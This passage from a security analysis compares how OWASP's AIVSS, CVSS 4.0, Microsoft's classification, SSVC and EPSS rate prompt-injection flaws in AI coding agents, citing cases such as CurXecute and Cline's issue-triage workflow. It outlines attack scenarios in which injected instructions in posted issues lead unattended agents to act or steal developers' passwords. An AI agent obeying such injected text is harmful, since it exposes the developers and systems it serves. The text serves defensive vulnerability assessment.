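The idea behind the formula is sensible. The same flaw does more harm in an agent that can run commands than in a program that only displays text. But the formula makes the victim's action matter less. With factors adding up to 8, as in one of OWASP's examples, the scores become:

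| User interaction | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Passive | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Active | 8.6 | 9.7 |

The score difference shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, and all three flaws become Critical. OWASP advises treating scores within the same band as equivalent, so a team following that advice would not prioritize an attack on an unattended agent over one that needs a user to accept a warning.

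The autonomy factor partly compensates. It is 0 if a person always has to approve the agent's actions and 1 if the agent acts alone in important systems. Lowering it from 1 to 0 would reduce the last score in the table to 9.6. But the factor measures who approves the actions, not who started the agent, so a developer who asks for a summary with all approvals turned off may get the same value as Cline's maintainers, who made no request.

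OWASP's treatment of unreliable models is harder to defend as a measure of exploitability. One of its ten factors is "non-determinism", the variation in an agent's behaviour when it receives the same input. More variation raises the score, so a model that obeys an injection only occasionally can score higher than one that obeys it every time. OWASP is right that unpredictable behaviour is difficult to test and contain, but an attacker would prefer the model that obeys reliably.

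The defence factor has a much larger effect. If an assessor counts an approval prompt as a partial defence, an AIVSS score of 9.7 falls to 8.1, and a strong defence would lower it to 6.5. The assessor must judge how well the prompt works, which the trust-prompt dispute did not settle.

Spektion's *AI Security* objects that AIVSS requires a published CVE and is hard to adopt, though Spektion sells a different approach. The first objection is overstated, since OWASP's own examples score scenarios without CVEs. But AIVSS does need a CVSS version 4.0 score, and OWASP warns against using version 3.1 scores instead. None of the eight scores in the table of published scores would qualify. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) still lists that vulnerability's version 4.0 severity as pending.

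### Microsoft's classification and the "Automatable" question

Microsoft also classifies the severity of AI flaws separately. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* defines "command injection" as injecting instructions that make a model deviate from its intended behaviour. Severity depends on who is affected. If only the attacker sees the altered response, the flaw is out of scope. It is more severe if other users see the response, or if the system uses it to make decisions that affect them.

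Under this classification, every attack that steals a developer's password would count as affecting someone else, whether the developer did nothing or accepted three warnings. The published summary doesn't use the victim's action to set the severity of command injection, and it doesn't specify how often a model has to obey the injected instructions. It requires only that the injection can substantially change the model's behaviour. The classification helps Microsoft decide which reports to accept, but it wouldn't help a team rank two attacks that harm the same people.

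Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a short series of questions that lead to a decision, such as whether to fix a flaw immediately. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes answers to some of these questions in CVE records, including "Automatable", which is whether an attacker can automate the attack. Version 4.0 of CVSS has an optional metric with the same name, which doesn't affect the score. Under FIRST's definition of that metric, the answer is yes only if an attacker can reliably automate four steps across many targets: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and making it work.

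This method comes closer than the others to capturing what makes unattended agents dangerous. An attacker could write a program that posts the same issue in hundreds of projects, and every vulnerable triage agent would start by itself. If each attack has to wait for a developer's request, the attacker can automate the first three steps but not the last.

CISA answered "no" for all three Microsoft flaws in the table, which fits the fact that those flaws require user interaction. It also answered "no" for CurXecute, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135*, although GitHub and NVD had both scored that flaw as requiring no user interaction. CISA gives no reason. It may have answered "no" because the victim has to make a request, or because the attacker has to get into each victim's Slack workspace.

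Assessors can disagree about whether an attack works "reliably" when the model obeys injected instructions only sometimes. A single attempt may be unreliable, but a program can keep trying with little effort, and a 2 percent success rate across a thousand projects would still yield about twenty victims. An assessor who considers the whole campaign would probably call the attack reliable, while one who considers a single attempt on one target might not.

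The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. GCVE lists 0.8 percent for CVE-2025-62222 on October 21, 2026, and CVELogic shows the estimate for CurXecute rising from 0.16 percent at the end of May 2026 to 1.72 percent in mid-June. Both estimates are low for flaws with severity scores of 8.5 or more. EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE, so it has no estimate for a workflow like Cline's, which someone very probably exploited.
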